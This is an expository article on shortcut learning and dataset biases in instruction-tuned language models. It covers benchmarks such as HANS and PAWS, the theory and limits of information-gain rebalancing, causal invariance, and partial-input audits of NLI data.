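# Dataset biases and shortcut learning in instruction-tuned language models, and whether rebalancing the training data improves generalisation

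## What dataset biases and shortcuts are

Shortcut learning is a failure of generalisation in which a model learns a rule that works on data like its training data but fails elsewhere, because the rule relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected many cases under this name. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. A system that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals see more of it than others.

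A dataset bias is a regularity in a dataset that links a feature of the input to the answer without determining the answer. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a language model, that relies on such a feature. A dataset can contain a bias that a particular model never picks up. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists "spurious correlations" and the "Clever Hans effect" as other names in use. The second comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.

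### Instruction tuning

A pretrained language model continues text. Instruction tuning teaches it to respond to requests instead, through supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) converted 62 existing research datasets into training data. They wrote ten plain-language templates for each dataset, turning a labelled film review, for example, into a question about whether the review is positive or negative, with the label as the answer. The model receives the instruction and answer as one sequence, but the loss (the error score that training reduces) counts only the answer's tokens, or word pieces, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The model can therefore use anything in the instruction as a clue to the answer.

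The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls instruction tuning standard practice. Current training mixtures are large. For example, the one in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) holds about 3.7 million text samples and covers mathematics, code, tool use, safety and multilingual conversation. Experiments on shortcuts tend to use older classification and question-answering datasets, where each item has a right answer and errors are easy to count.

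### Three kinds of feature

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, sort the features of an input into three kinds, which can be illustrated with the task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. A non-predictive feature, such as whether the review has an even number of words, doesn't help predict the label. A causal feature determines the label, as the reviewer's judgement of the film does here. A biased feature is predictive but not causal. Negation words are the standard example. In many datasets "not" appears more often in negative reviews than in positive ones, so its presence is evidence about the label, but it doesn't determine the label, since a reviewer who "cannot forget" a film is probably praising it.

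The biased feature here is the mere presence of the word "not". A model that has learned the shortcut outputs "negative" whenever the word occurs, whereas the intended rule is to combine "not" with whatever it negates. A remedy that made models ignore negation altogether would also cause errors, because negation can reverse a judgement, as in "not good".

Du, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*, treat the answer Y to a text X as depending on a semantic relationship f_S(X), which holds in every dataset, and a biased relationship g_B(X), which varies from dataset to dataset. This distinction works well for film reviews, where people agree on what the label is supposed to measure. It is harder to apply to complex tasks, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

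### Why training does not separate a shortcut from the intended rule

The loss for one training example is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives the recorded answer y after the input x. The loss does not depend on how the model arrived at that probability. Suppose a negative review contains the word "not". One model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 because it has combined the meanings of all the words, and another gives it 0.95 because of the "not" alone. Both have a loss of about 0.05 in natural logarithms.

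The only reviews that can favour one rule over the other are those on which the two disagree, which are positive reviews with a negation word and negative reviews without one. Where these are rare, a model can keep the shortcut and make few errors, or memorise the exceptions. Which rule it learns then depends heavily on which is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that the usual optimisation methods tend to find simple functions.

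Testing a model on held-out examples from the same dataset (an in-distribution test) does not expose the shortcut, because those examples contain the same regularity. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem, training a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the positions were changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. More data alone does not fix this, since large datasets usually contain many such regularities too.

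### Where the biases come from

Annotators' habits are one source of dataset bias. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed about 2,500 crowdworkers the captions of photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). Workers could imitate these examples by generalising the caption, adding a purpose or changing the activity. A worker with many captions to get through may well do so, and the words in the resulting sentences can then predict the label without the caption. Bowman and colleagues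 caught a few workers reusing one sentence for many captions, and warned against it.

Templates and programs can also introduce spurious patterns. Bowman and colleagues note that SICK, an earlier inference dataset, acquired such patterns from its partly automatic construction. In instruction tuning, the wording of the instructions can contain them too. Song and colleagues cite work that traces some shortcuts to correlations within instructions, but add that there is still little research on this. Many instruction datasets now contain answers that a stronger model wrote, a method that *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025) describes as distillation. These answers presumably reflect that model's verbal habits.

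The choice of source material can also introduce bias. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) examined a dataset of Quora question pairs in which the non-matching pairs came mostly from related questions. Few of these non-matching pairs shared most of their words, and of the roughly 1,000 pairs in the whole dataset with exactly the same words, 80% were paraphrases. Compilers sometimes anticipate such problems. According to its notes, the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* includes at most 30 reviews per film because reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings. Without this cap, a film's title could have become a strong clue to the label.

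Finally, text covers some people and topics more than others. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question-answering dataset whose answers are all well-known figures. A model trained on it can learn to pick famous candidates, and will then do badly when the right answer is someone obscure.

Social stereotypes are one kind of dataset bias. Du and colleagues give the example of the unfinished sentence "The physician hired the secretary because", which continues with "he" more often than "she" in a gender-biased corpus. Gender predicts the next word here without determining it, much as "not" predicts a negative label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions. The tool came to prefer men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the names of women's colleges also revealed gender. But many dataset biases involve no social group,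 and Song and colleagues explicitly exclude cultural and social bias from their use of the term. Not every unfair decision by a model comes from a shortcut, either. Evidence that a method removes a word-overlap shortcut therefore does not show that it also removes stereotypes.

### The tasks and datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) asks whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis. The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral.

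- SNLI is the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues, with about 570,000 pairs.
- MNLI has 433,000 pairs, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, drew from ten genres of written and spoken English.
- HANS has 30,000 pairs, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated from templates to expose three shortcuts based on shared words and sentence structure.

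Paraphrase identification asks whether two sentences mean the same.

- QQP is the set of Quora question pairs, about 400,000 of them.
- MRPC has a few thousand sentence pairs from online news, according to Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a benchmark that also includes MNLI, QQP and SST-2.
- PAWS is Zhang and colleagues' own set of 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, some of them paraphrases and some not.

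Sentiment analysis asks whether a text is positive or negative.

- SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews with human labels.
- IMDB is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, with 25,000 strongly positive or negative reviews for training and as many for testing.

Question answering takes two forms here.

- SQuAD has over 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles; in the design of Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, every answer is a stretch of the passage.
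- TriviaQA has 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, for which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered evidence documents separately.

HANS and PAWS are challenge sets in which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. One HANS item has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The lexical overlap shortcut outputs "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so it outputs "entailment" here. But in the premise the actor pays the doctor, so the correct label is "non-entailment". The shortcut would also output "entailment" for the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which uses the same words, and there it would be correct.

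Training on MNLI does little to discourage this rule, because few examples contradict it. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, compared with 2,158 that support it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could fit them by learning a second shortcut based on negation and still keep the first.

A PAWS item pairs "Can a bad person become good?" with "Can a good person become bad?". Both questions contain the same six words, so a rule that compares only the words would label them "paraphrase". The correct label is "not a paraphrase", because the first question is about improvement and the second is about corruption. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on Quora Question Pairs (QQP). It scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases,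 so a model that answered "paraphrase" every time would score roughly the same as BERT. Answering "not a paraphrase" every time would score about 69%, which is a useful baseline for judging accuracies on that part of PAWS.

### How far a model has to generalise

The smallest shift from the training data is to a transfer test set, a different dataset for the same task. Sun and colleagues, for example, train on MNLI and test on SNLI, and also pair QQP with MRPC, SST-2 with IMDB, and SQuAD with SQuAD 2.0. The size of the shift depends on the pair. *Lost in Inference*, a 2024 paper on NLI benchmarks, describes MNLI as sourced and validated in a similar way to SNLI, so both may reflect the same annotator habits, and a shortcut learned from MNLI may still work on SNLI. SQuAD and SQuAD 2.0 are even closer, because SQuAD 2.0 consists of the original questions plus 53,775 unanswerable ones on the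 same paragraphs, according to the *Question Answering Survey* (2021).

A challenge set deliberately breaks a particular regularity, so it provides good evidence about that shortcut but poor evidence about others. It becomes less informative once similar examples enter the training data. For a model trained on PAWS-style pairs, for example, PAWS is close to an in-distribution test.

New tasks differ most from the training data. Wei and colleagues used a strict standard, counting a dataset as unseen only if the training mixture contained no dataset of the same task type. To test NLI, they removed every NLI and paraphrase dataset. Under this standard, instruction tuning helped their largest models but hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the benefits of fine-tuning may not extend to tasks outside the mixture.

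Claims that a debiasing method gives "better generalisation" often rest on transfer test sets and challenge sets. Good results on these sets can show that a model depends less on a known shortcut, or that a gain carries over to a similar dataset. Showing that cleaning up paraphrase data also improves a model on a task it never trained on requires a separate test on such a task.

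## What balancing a dataset can guarantee in theory

Rebalancing aims to produce a training set in which a biased feature no longer helps predict the answer. Sun and colleagues express this aim as an equation in their method, information gain-guided causal intervention debiasing (ICD), which uses a language model to rewrite training examples until a chosen feature carries almost no information about the answer. The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee is narrower than the phrase "unbiased dataset" suggests, because it covers only the chosen feature and describes the data, not the rule a model learns from them.

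### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an answer Y takes each value y with probability P(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ_y P(y) log₂ P(y)

A dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews has a label entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. With 90% positive reviews, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because guessing "positive" is then usually correct.

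Now let B be a feature of the input, such as whether a review contains a negation word. The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows B:

H(Y|B) = −Σ_b P(b) Σ_y P(y|b) log₂ P(y|b)

The information gain is the difference between the two, IG(Y,B) = H(Y) − H(Y|B). It is never negative. It is zero if B doesn't help predict the answer, and it equals H(Y) if B fully determines the answer.

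This calculation does not account for why a feature predicts the label. In restaurant reviews, for example, the word "delicious" has a positive information gain because it expresses a favourable opinion of the food. A person or another method therefore has to decide which features count as biased before the criterion is useful.

### From zero gain to equal counts

ICD requires IG(Y,B) = 0, which means that H(Y|B) = H(Y). Writing out both entropies and collecting the terms gives

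Σ_b Σ_y P(b) P(y|b) [log₂ P(y) − log₂ P(y|b)] = 0

Every term vanishes if P(y|b) = P(y) for all values of y and b. Sun and colleagues show only that this condition is sufficient, but it is also necessary. For each b, the sum over y is the negative of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and this measure is zero only when the two are identical. Zero gain therefore means exactly that the answer and the feature are statistically independent, or P(Y|B) = P(Y). (Sun and colleagues' appendix omits the minus sign from the definition of entropy, which does no harm because it is missing on both sides of the equation.)

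The next step needs an extra assumption. Sun and colleagues take all answers to be equally common, on the grounds that nobody has prior knowledge about the answers and that an uneven distribution would introduce a bias of its own. Then P(y_i|b) = P(y_j|b) for any two answers, and in terms of counts

N(y_i, b) = N(y_j, b)

where N(y, b) is the number of examples with answer y and feature value b. Zero gain doesn't require this. Take 800 positive and 200 negative reviews, with a negation word in 160 of the positive and 40 of the negative ones. Reviews are 80% positive with or without a negation word, so the gain is zero, yet the counts are far from equal. No rewriting that leaves the labels alone could make them equal for both values of the feature. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem in their three classification tasks by sampling equal numbers of each label at the start.

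Question answering is harder to balance, because an answer can be almost any name. Sun and colleagues sort the people named as answers into well-known and little-known, and aim for equal numbers of each. This doesn't guarantee that a model choosing among the names in a passage gains nothing from using fame as a clue. Suppose each of 100 passages mentions three famous people and one obscure person, and the answer is famous in 50 cases. An obscure candidate is then right 50% of the time and each famous one about 17% of the time on average, so obscurity becomes a clue to the answer.

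### A worked example

Consider 1,000 reviews, half of them positive.

| | Negation word | No negation word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Negative | 300 | 200 | 500 |

If we don't know whether a review contains a negation word, the uncertainty about its label is 1 bit. Of the 400 reviews with a negation word, 75% are negative, which leaves 0.811 bits. Of the 600 without one, a third are negative, which leaves 0.918 bits. The conditional entropy is 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.918 ≈ 0.875, so the information gain is about 0.12 bits.

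Rewriting a review changes whether it has a negation word but not its label. Zero gain then requires as many positive as negative reviews with a negation word. The difference is now 200, and each rewrite can reduce it by at most one, so the minimum is 200 rewrites. Sun and colleagues treat the search for this minimum as a linear programming problem, which means minimising a total subject to linear constraints. Here several solutions tie:

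| Rewrites | Positive with negation | Negative with negation | Share of all reviews with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add negation to 200 positive reviews | 300 | 300 | 60% |
| Add it to 100 positive, remove it from 100 negative | 200 | 200 | 40% |
| Remove negation from 200 negative reviews | 100 | 100 | 20% |

Any other split of the 200 also works, so there are 201 solutions. The information gain is zero in all of them, so neither the criterion nor the preference for few rewrites favours any of them. They could still affect a model differently, because they differ in how many positive reviews with a negation word it sees.

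Weighting the examples can also reach zero, without changing the text. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) defines a jointly balanced dataset as one in which each example has the weight P(y)P(b)/P(y,b). In the example, positive reviews with a negation word get a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 2/3, while the weights without a negation word are 3/4 and 3/2. The weighted counts are then 200, 200, 300 and 300. Deleting reviews also works, but it would leave at most 600 of the 1,000 if positive and negative reviews stay equally common. *When More is Less* (2023), a paper on combining hospital datasets, gives some evidence that losing data matters. It reports that balancing by deletion often helped but sometimes failed, and that it helped more consistently in a comparison that held the amount of data fixed.

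### What it means to set a feature

The causal part of ICD concerns how a review acquires its new feature. Du and colleagues draw a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their graph, the meaning of a text determines the answer, while the bias B only correlates with it. Conditioning on B = b means looking only at the examples where B already equals b. The intervention do(B = b), in Judea Pearl's notation, means setting B to b whatever its previous value and leaving everything that B does not affect unchanged.

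In the worked example, P(negative | B = yes) is 0.75. If an editor added a negation word to each of the 600 reviews without one, without changing any opinion, all 1,000 reviews would contain a negation word and half would still be negative, so P(negative | do(B = yes)) would be 0.5. That figure follows from the instruction to preserve opinions, so it isn't evidence that negation has no effect on sentiment. An editor who just put "not" in front of adjectives would change many of the labels.

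In ICD, a language model edits the examples. Sun and colleagues describe a favourable film review in which replacing "remembering" with "cannot forget" adds a negation word but keeps the label positive. They edit only as many examples as they need for balance, then check whether each rewritten text has the intended feature value. For negation, they look for words from a fixed list.

Confirming that an edit changed the intended feature does not show that everything else stayed the same. "Cannot forget" is arguably more emphatic than "remembering", so swapping one for the other may change more than the intended feature. Some features cannot be changed on their own. Sun and colleagues note that changing a person's popularity means replacing the person. Similarly, changing the overlap between two sentences requires changing some of their words.

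The language model may also leave traces of its own style. Suppose it adds negation to 200 positive reviews and another model can recognise all the rewritten texts. They are all positive, so the feature "looks rewritten" has an information gain of about 0.24 bits, roughly twice the gain that the rewriting removed. The equation for negation words would not show this new shortcut. The example is a worst case, since real traces would be less reliable.

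### What zero gain leaves in the data

Two features can each have zero gain and still fix the answer between them. Here is a set of 1,000 reviews that differ in length and punctuation:

| | Exclamation mark | No exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 250 positive | 250 negative |
| Long | 250 negative | 250 positive |

Half of the short reviews are positive, as are half of the long ones, half of those with an exclamation mark and half of those without. Length and exclamation marks each have zero information gain on their own, but they have a gain of 1 bit together, because every combination of the two has only one label. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR). A model could learn it and score 100% on an in-distribution test without understanding the reviews.

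The same thing can happen with rewritten text. When the 200 rewrites are split evenly between positive and negative reviews, "looks rewritten" has zero gain on its own. But the rewritten reviews with a negation word are all positive and those without one are all negative, so the two features together again have a gain of about 0.24 bits. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no features have over a million combinations.

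Balancing a continuous feature in bins raises a different problem, because binning can discard information about the label. Sun and colleagues sort the word overlap between two sentences into three bins, with boundaries at 0.4 and 0.6, and balance the labels within each bin. Zero gain for the bins doesn't imply zero gain for the overlap itself. For example, the top bin could contain equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, with the paraphrases clustered near 1.0 and the others near 0.65. This is a realistic concern for the Quora question pairs, where most pairs with exactly the same words are paraphrases, and balancing the top bin as a whole may not change that. PAWS tests how models handle such pairs.

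Finally, the equation places no condition on features that nobody has balanced. ICD balances only the most prominent feature it finds for each task. For paraphrase identification this is word overlap, although the list also includes similar syntax and similar keywords. Balancing word overlap may make those other features less predictive, but does not guarantee it.

Schrouff and colleagues tested data balancing on images of digits that a network had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. They first added coloured noise that correlated with the label. Balancing the data raised accuracy from 72% to 88% on images where the colour was uninformative, and from 38% to 84% in the worst combination of label and colour. They then added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced the data only for colour. On images where neither the colour nor the cross was informative,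 accuracy was 65% overall and 56% in the worst group.

### An earlier criterion of the same kind

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defined a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives information about the label. For every feature x_i, such as the presence of a particular word, p(y|x_i) must be uniform. Four years later, Sun and colleagues set a very similar criterion for an unbiased instruction-tuning dataset. They do not cite the earlier paper, and they describe themselves as, to the best of their knowledge, the first to set strict criteria for such a dataset.

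Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, pointed out that "uniform" could be relaxed to "independent" without affecting Gardner and colleagues' claims. Independence means zero information gain, so ICD's intermediate condition is the same as Eisenstein's, and its equal counts match Gardner and colleagues' original condition. At most, ICD is the first to apply these conditions to instruction data and to offer a procedure that achieves the balance on features more abstract than single words.

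Gardner and colleagues went further than ICD by treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Even "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would not rely on it alone. They acknowledged that using the word is sensible if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately, but their criterion is for testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

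Gardner and colleagues also modelled how biased data come about. In their model, a contributor draws examples from an unbiased source but, when a feature appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability r. The share of examples with the feature that have the favoured label is then 1/(2 − r). The share of 0.75 in the worked example corresponds to r = 2/3, as if contributors had discarded two out of every three positive reviews with a negation word. The share does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more from the same contributors would leave it at 0.75. They offer the model as an approximation to the result of human bias, not as a description of contributors' psychology.

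Another simplification in ICD is to accept approximately equal counts, which Sun and colleagues justify by arguing that language models are unlikely to learn slight differences. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI, the photo-caption inference dataset. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical evidence of a link to it with the 50 words with the weakest. The average probability of the label differed by 8 to 15 percentage points between the two groups. Words with strong statistical evidence are often common ones with only a small imbalance, such as "for" and "to". One-word inputs are unnatural and the groups also contained heavily skewed words, so this result doesn't refute Sun and colleagues, but it makes their assumption less safe.

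Gardner and colleagues also proved that if edits to different features are independent, a biased feature becomes uninformative in the edited examples only if the edits always flip that feature or change the label half of the time. ICD's edits never change the label. They can still balance a feature because ICD uses the label and the feature to choose which examples to edit, whereas the proof assumes that examples are chosen at random. ICD does not select examples this way for the other words that its edits happen to change. Gardner and colleagues call their independence assumptions very strong and treat the result as a guideline.

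### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that balancing single words is not enough and that balancing everything is too much. Their example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no word on its own helps predict the label. A model can fit the data by learning what the words mean or by memorising the pairs. If it memorises "very good" as positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

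Blocking this would mean balancing pairs of words as well. But the phrases have the XOR pattern, where only the pairs carry information about sentiment, so balancing the pairs would leave nothing to learn. More generally, if the longest text in a dataset has n features, balancing every combination of up to n features removes all of the signal. Information gain cannot distinguish a harmful combination, such as length with punctuation, from a meaningful one, such as "not" with "good". Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

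They also argue that some correlations are worth keeping. Readers constantly fill gaps in a text with assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would handle ordinary, incomplete text badly. The point applies to ICD's treatment of popularity. A question that mentions "Lincoln" without other context is probably about the president, and a model that had learned to ignore fame would no longer make that reasonable guess.

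This argument is against removing every correlation, which ICD doesn't attempt. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn. Their proposals include training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer. For example, they gave a sentiment classifier a sentence about a film that, to the writer's "great surprise", turned out different than expected. It's unclear from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Some forms of rebalancing overlap with their first proposal, since adding negation to positive reviews also gives the model more varied examples of negation.

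### Information and causation can come apart

Eisenstein used a small artificial grammar to distinguish two properties that people often conflate when they call a feature "spurious", although neither implies the other. A feature is uninformative if it doesn't help predict the label. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature wouldn't change the label.

If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" would not make the review negative. Rebalancing ought to remove this sort of correlation, because another group of reviewers may have different tastes.

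The opposite case involves negation. Suppose that 80% of positive reviews use a plain verb with a favourable adjective ("was great") and 20% use a negated verb with an unfavourable one ("wasn't disappointing"), while 80% of negative reviews use a plain verb with an unfavourable adjective and 20% negate a favourable one. Negation is equally common in both classes and has zero gain, but favourable adjectives occur in 80% of positive reviews and only 20% of negative ones. Raising the share of negative reviews that negate a favourable adjective to 80% would make the adjectives uninformative too. But negation would then occur in 20% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones, so it would predict the sentiment instead. Negation and the adjective are both uninformative only if each type of review makes up exactly half of its class, and even then changing the verb or the adjective alone would reverse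 a review's sentiment.

Eisenstein concludes that identifying which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task. He adds that balancing negation but not adjectives needs a justification that neither idea provides. One he suggests is that a feature should preferably be informative about only a few tasks. So in ICD's standard example, the choice to balance negation rests on a judgement about language that does not come from the equation.

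*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance for the model instead of the label. Let X(z) be the text as it would be if an irrelevant property Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z. For instance, changing the cuisine in a restaurant review should not change the predicted sentiment. Zero gain is a property of the training data, so it doesn't ensure that the model is counterfactually invariant.

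Nobody can observe both versions of most texts, so Veitch and colleagues looked for signs of invariance in ordinary data. What to look for depends on the direction of causation:

- In MNLI, the inference dataset from ten genres, workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label is a cause of the text. An invariant model's predictions are then independent of Z among examples with the same label.
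- With votes on whether a product review is helpful, people vote after reading, so the text is a cause of the label. If a hidden common cause links Z to the votes, an invariant model's predictions are independent of Z across all examples.

A model can meet these conditions without being invariant, and enforcing the wrong condition can hurt. In a test on MNLI with negation words as Z, a training penalty based on the condition for label-first data greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while a penalty based on the other condition did not help.

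Veitch and colleagues also prove a result about transfer to a new dataset that has the same causal structure and label frequencies and differs only in the non-causal link between Z and the label. Under some further conditions, the invariant model with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution is also the best invariant model on the new one. This supports the hope that removing a shortcut helps on another dataset for the same task, but the result does not extend to a new task, where the labels mean something else. Veitch and colleagues add that it isn't obvious how to apply their approach to more complicated structures such as question answering.

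Schrouff and colleagues found that the direction of causation matters for balancing too. They added an artificial word ending to Amazon reviews so that it correlated with helpfulness, then fine-tuned BERT on them. In a test where the ending was uninformative, joint balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 9% to 40%, but raised overall accuracy only from 56% to 58%. Their analysis indicates that balancing need not produce the best available model when the text causes the label.

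### Features that a reader needs

Invariance is the right goal for cuisines and directors' names, but it is the wrong one for negation. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make this objection to Veitch and colleagues' approach, and also to Gardner and colleagues' demand that every word be uninformative. They describe features with two probabilities:

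- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature changed.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review is rarely necessary or sufficient for the label. Negation is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise that a difference adds up to a large sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction, but many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Word overlap is similar, because replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually destroys an entailment. Joshi and colleagues argue that most of the biased features in the research literature are necessary in this way.

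This changes how one should test a model. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes two kinds of test that can expose spurious correlations. Invariance tests change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, while sensitivity tests make a small change that reverses the true label and check that the prediction changes too. A model that never changed its prediction in response to a necessary feature such as negation would fail the sensitivity test.

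Balancing the labels does not guarantee that a model will generalise from one group of examples to another. Joshi and colleagues divided MNLI into two groups by a feature and made the labels equally common within each group. They then trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on one group and tested it on the other. When the feature was an irrelevant "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, performance was about the same in both groups. When the feature was word overlap, models trained on the high-overlap group did poorly on low-overlap examples, particularly entailments. Overlap and label were uncorrelated in the training data, but the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may only require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap example may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

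Training on only one group is harsher than ordinary rebalancing, in which the model sees both, but the experiment still shows that a model can fail after balancing because it lacks knowledge rather than because it uses a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues think that balancing helps with necessary features mainly because it gives more weight to rare combinations, such as double negation in a positive review. They expect that models will need to be larger or to train on more examples of these combinations.

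On this account, some of the 201 solutions to the worked example are better than others. Adding negation to 200 positive reviews gives a model 300 positive reviews that contain a negation word. Removing negation from 200 negative reviews leaves only the original 100 such reviews, and fewer examples of how negation makes a review negative.

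## Audits of training and benchmark data

Researchers check datasets for biases in two main ways. They count how often a feature occurs with each answer, or they hide part of the input that the task requires and test whether a model still finds the answer. The second method, called a partial-input baseline, works even if researchers don't know beforehand which feature is biased.

### Answering with half of the input

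In natural language inference, the label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. To test this, researchers delete the premise from every example, train a new model on the hypotheses, and compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

Two groups independently tested how well a classifier could label natural language inference examples from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI hypotheses correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis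 Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat the majority baseline on six of the ten.

The words that predicted the labels appear to reflect the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. Most of the photo captions describe an activity, so a worker could contradict almost any of them by writing that the person was asleep. Entailed hypotheses often contained "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example that SNLI's instructions gave to workers. Gururangan and colleagues found that length also helped predict the label, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral and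 about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

A high partial-input score does not always mean that a dataset is badly made. In one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, which asks about the properties of people and things in a sentence, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. Some of this accuracy came from ordinary knowledge of words, since no premise is needed to judge that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

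In another dataset, FN+, a program made the hypotheses by swapping words in the premises, which produced some ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled "entailed", 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled "not entailed". The model beat the majority baseline by less than four percentage points, but the automatic edits had still left traces that predicted the label.

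### Counting a single feature

A partial-input baseline reveals that clues exist but not what they are. Counting can identify them. Take an invented inference dataset of 30,000 hypotheses, with 10,000 for each of the three labels, in which 100 hypotheses contain the word "sleeping":

| | Contradiction | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No "sleeping" | 9,910 | 19,990 | 29,900 |

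The odds ratio measures how strong the association is. With the word, the odds of a contradiction are 90 to 10, or 9. Without it they are 9,910 to 19,990, or about 0.5. The odds ratio is therefore about 18, where 1 would mean no association.

A z-statistic measures how strong the evidence is that the association isn't due to chance. Gardner and colleagues use

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the feature carried no information. With p̂ = 0.9, p₀ = 1/3 and n = 100, z is about 12.

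The two measures can rank words differently. Suppose "for" occurs in 3,000 hypotheses, of which 1,350 are neutral. Its odds ratio for the neutral label is only 1.7, but its z-statistic is 13.6, higher than for "sleeping", because "for" occurs in many more hypotheses. A word that occurs three times, always with the same label, has a z-statistic of about 2.4. An audit of thousands of words will find many such cases by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their 1% significance level by the number of words they tested in SNLI, about 28,000, so a word needs a z-statistic of about 5 to count as significant.

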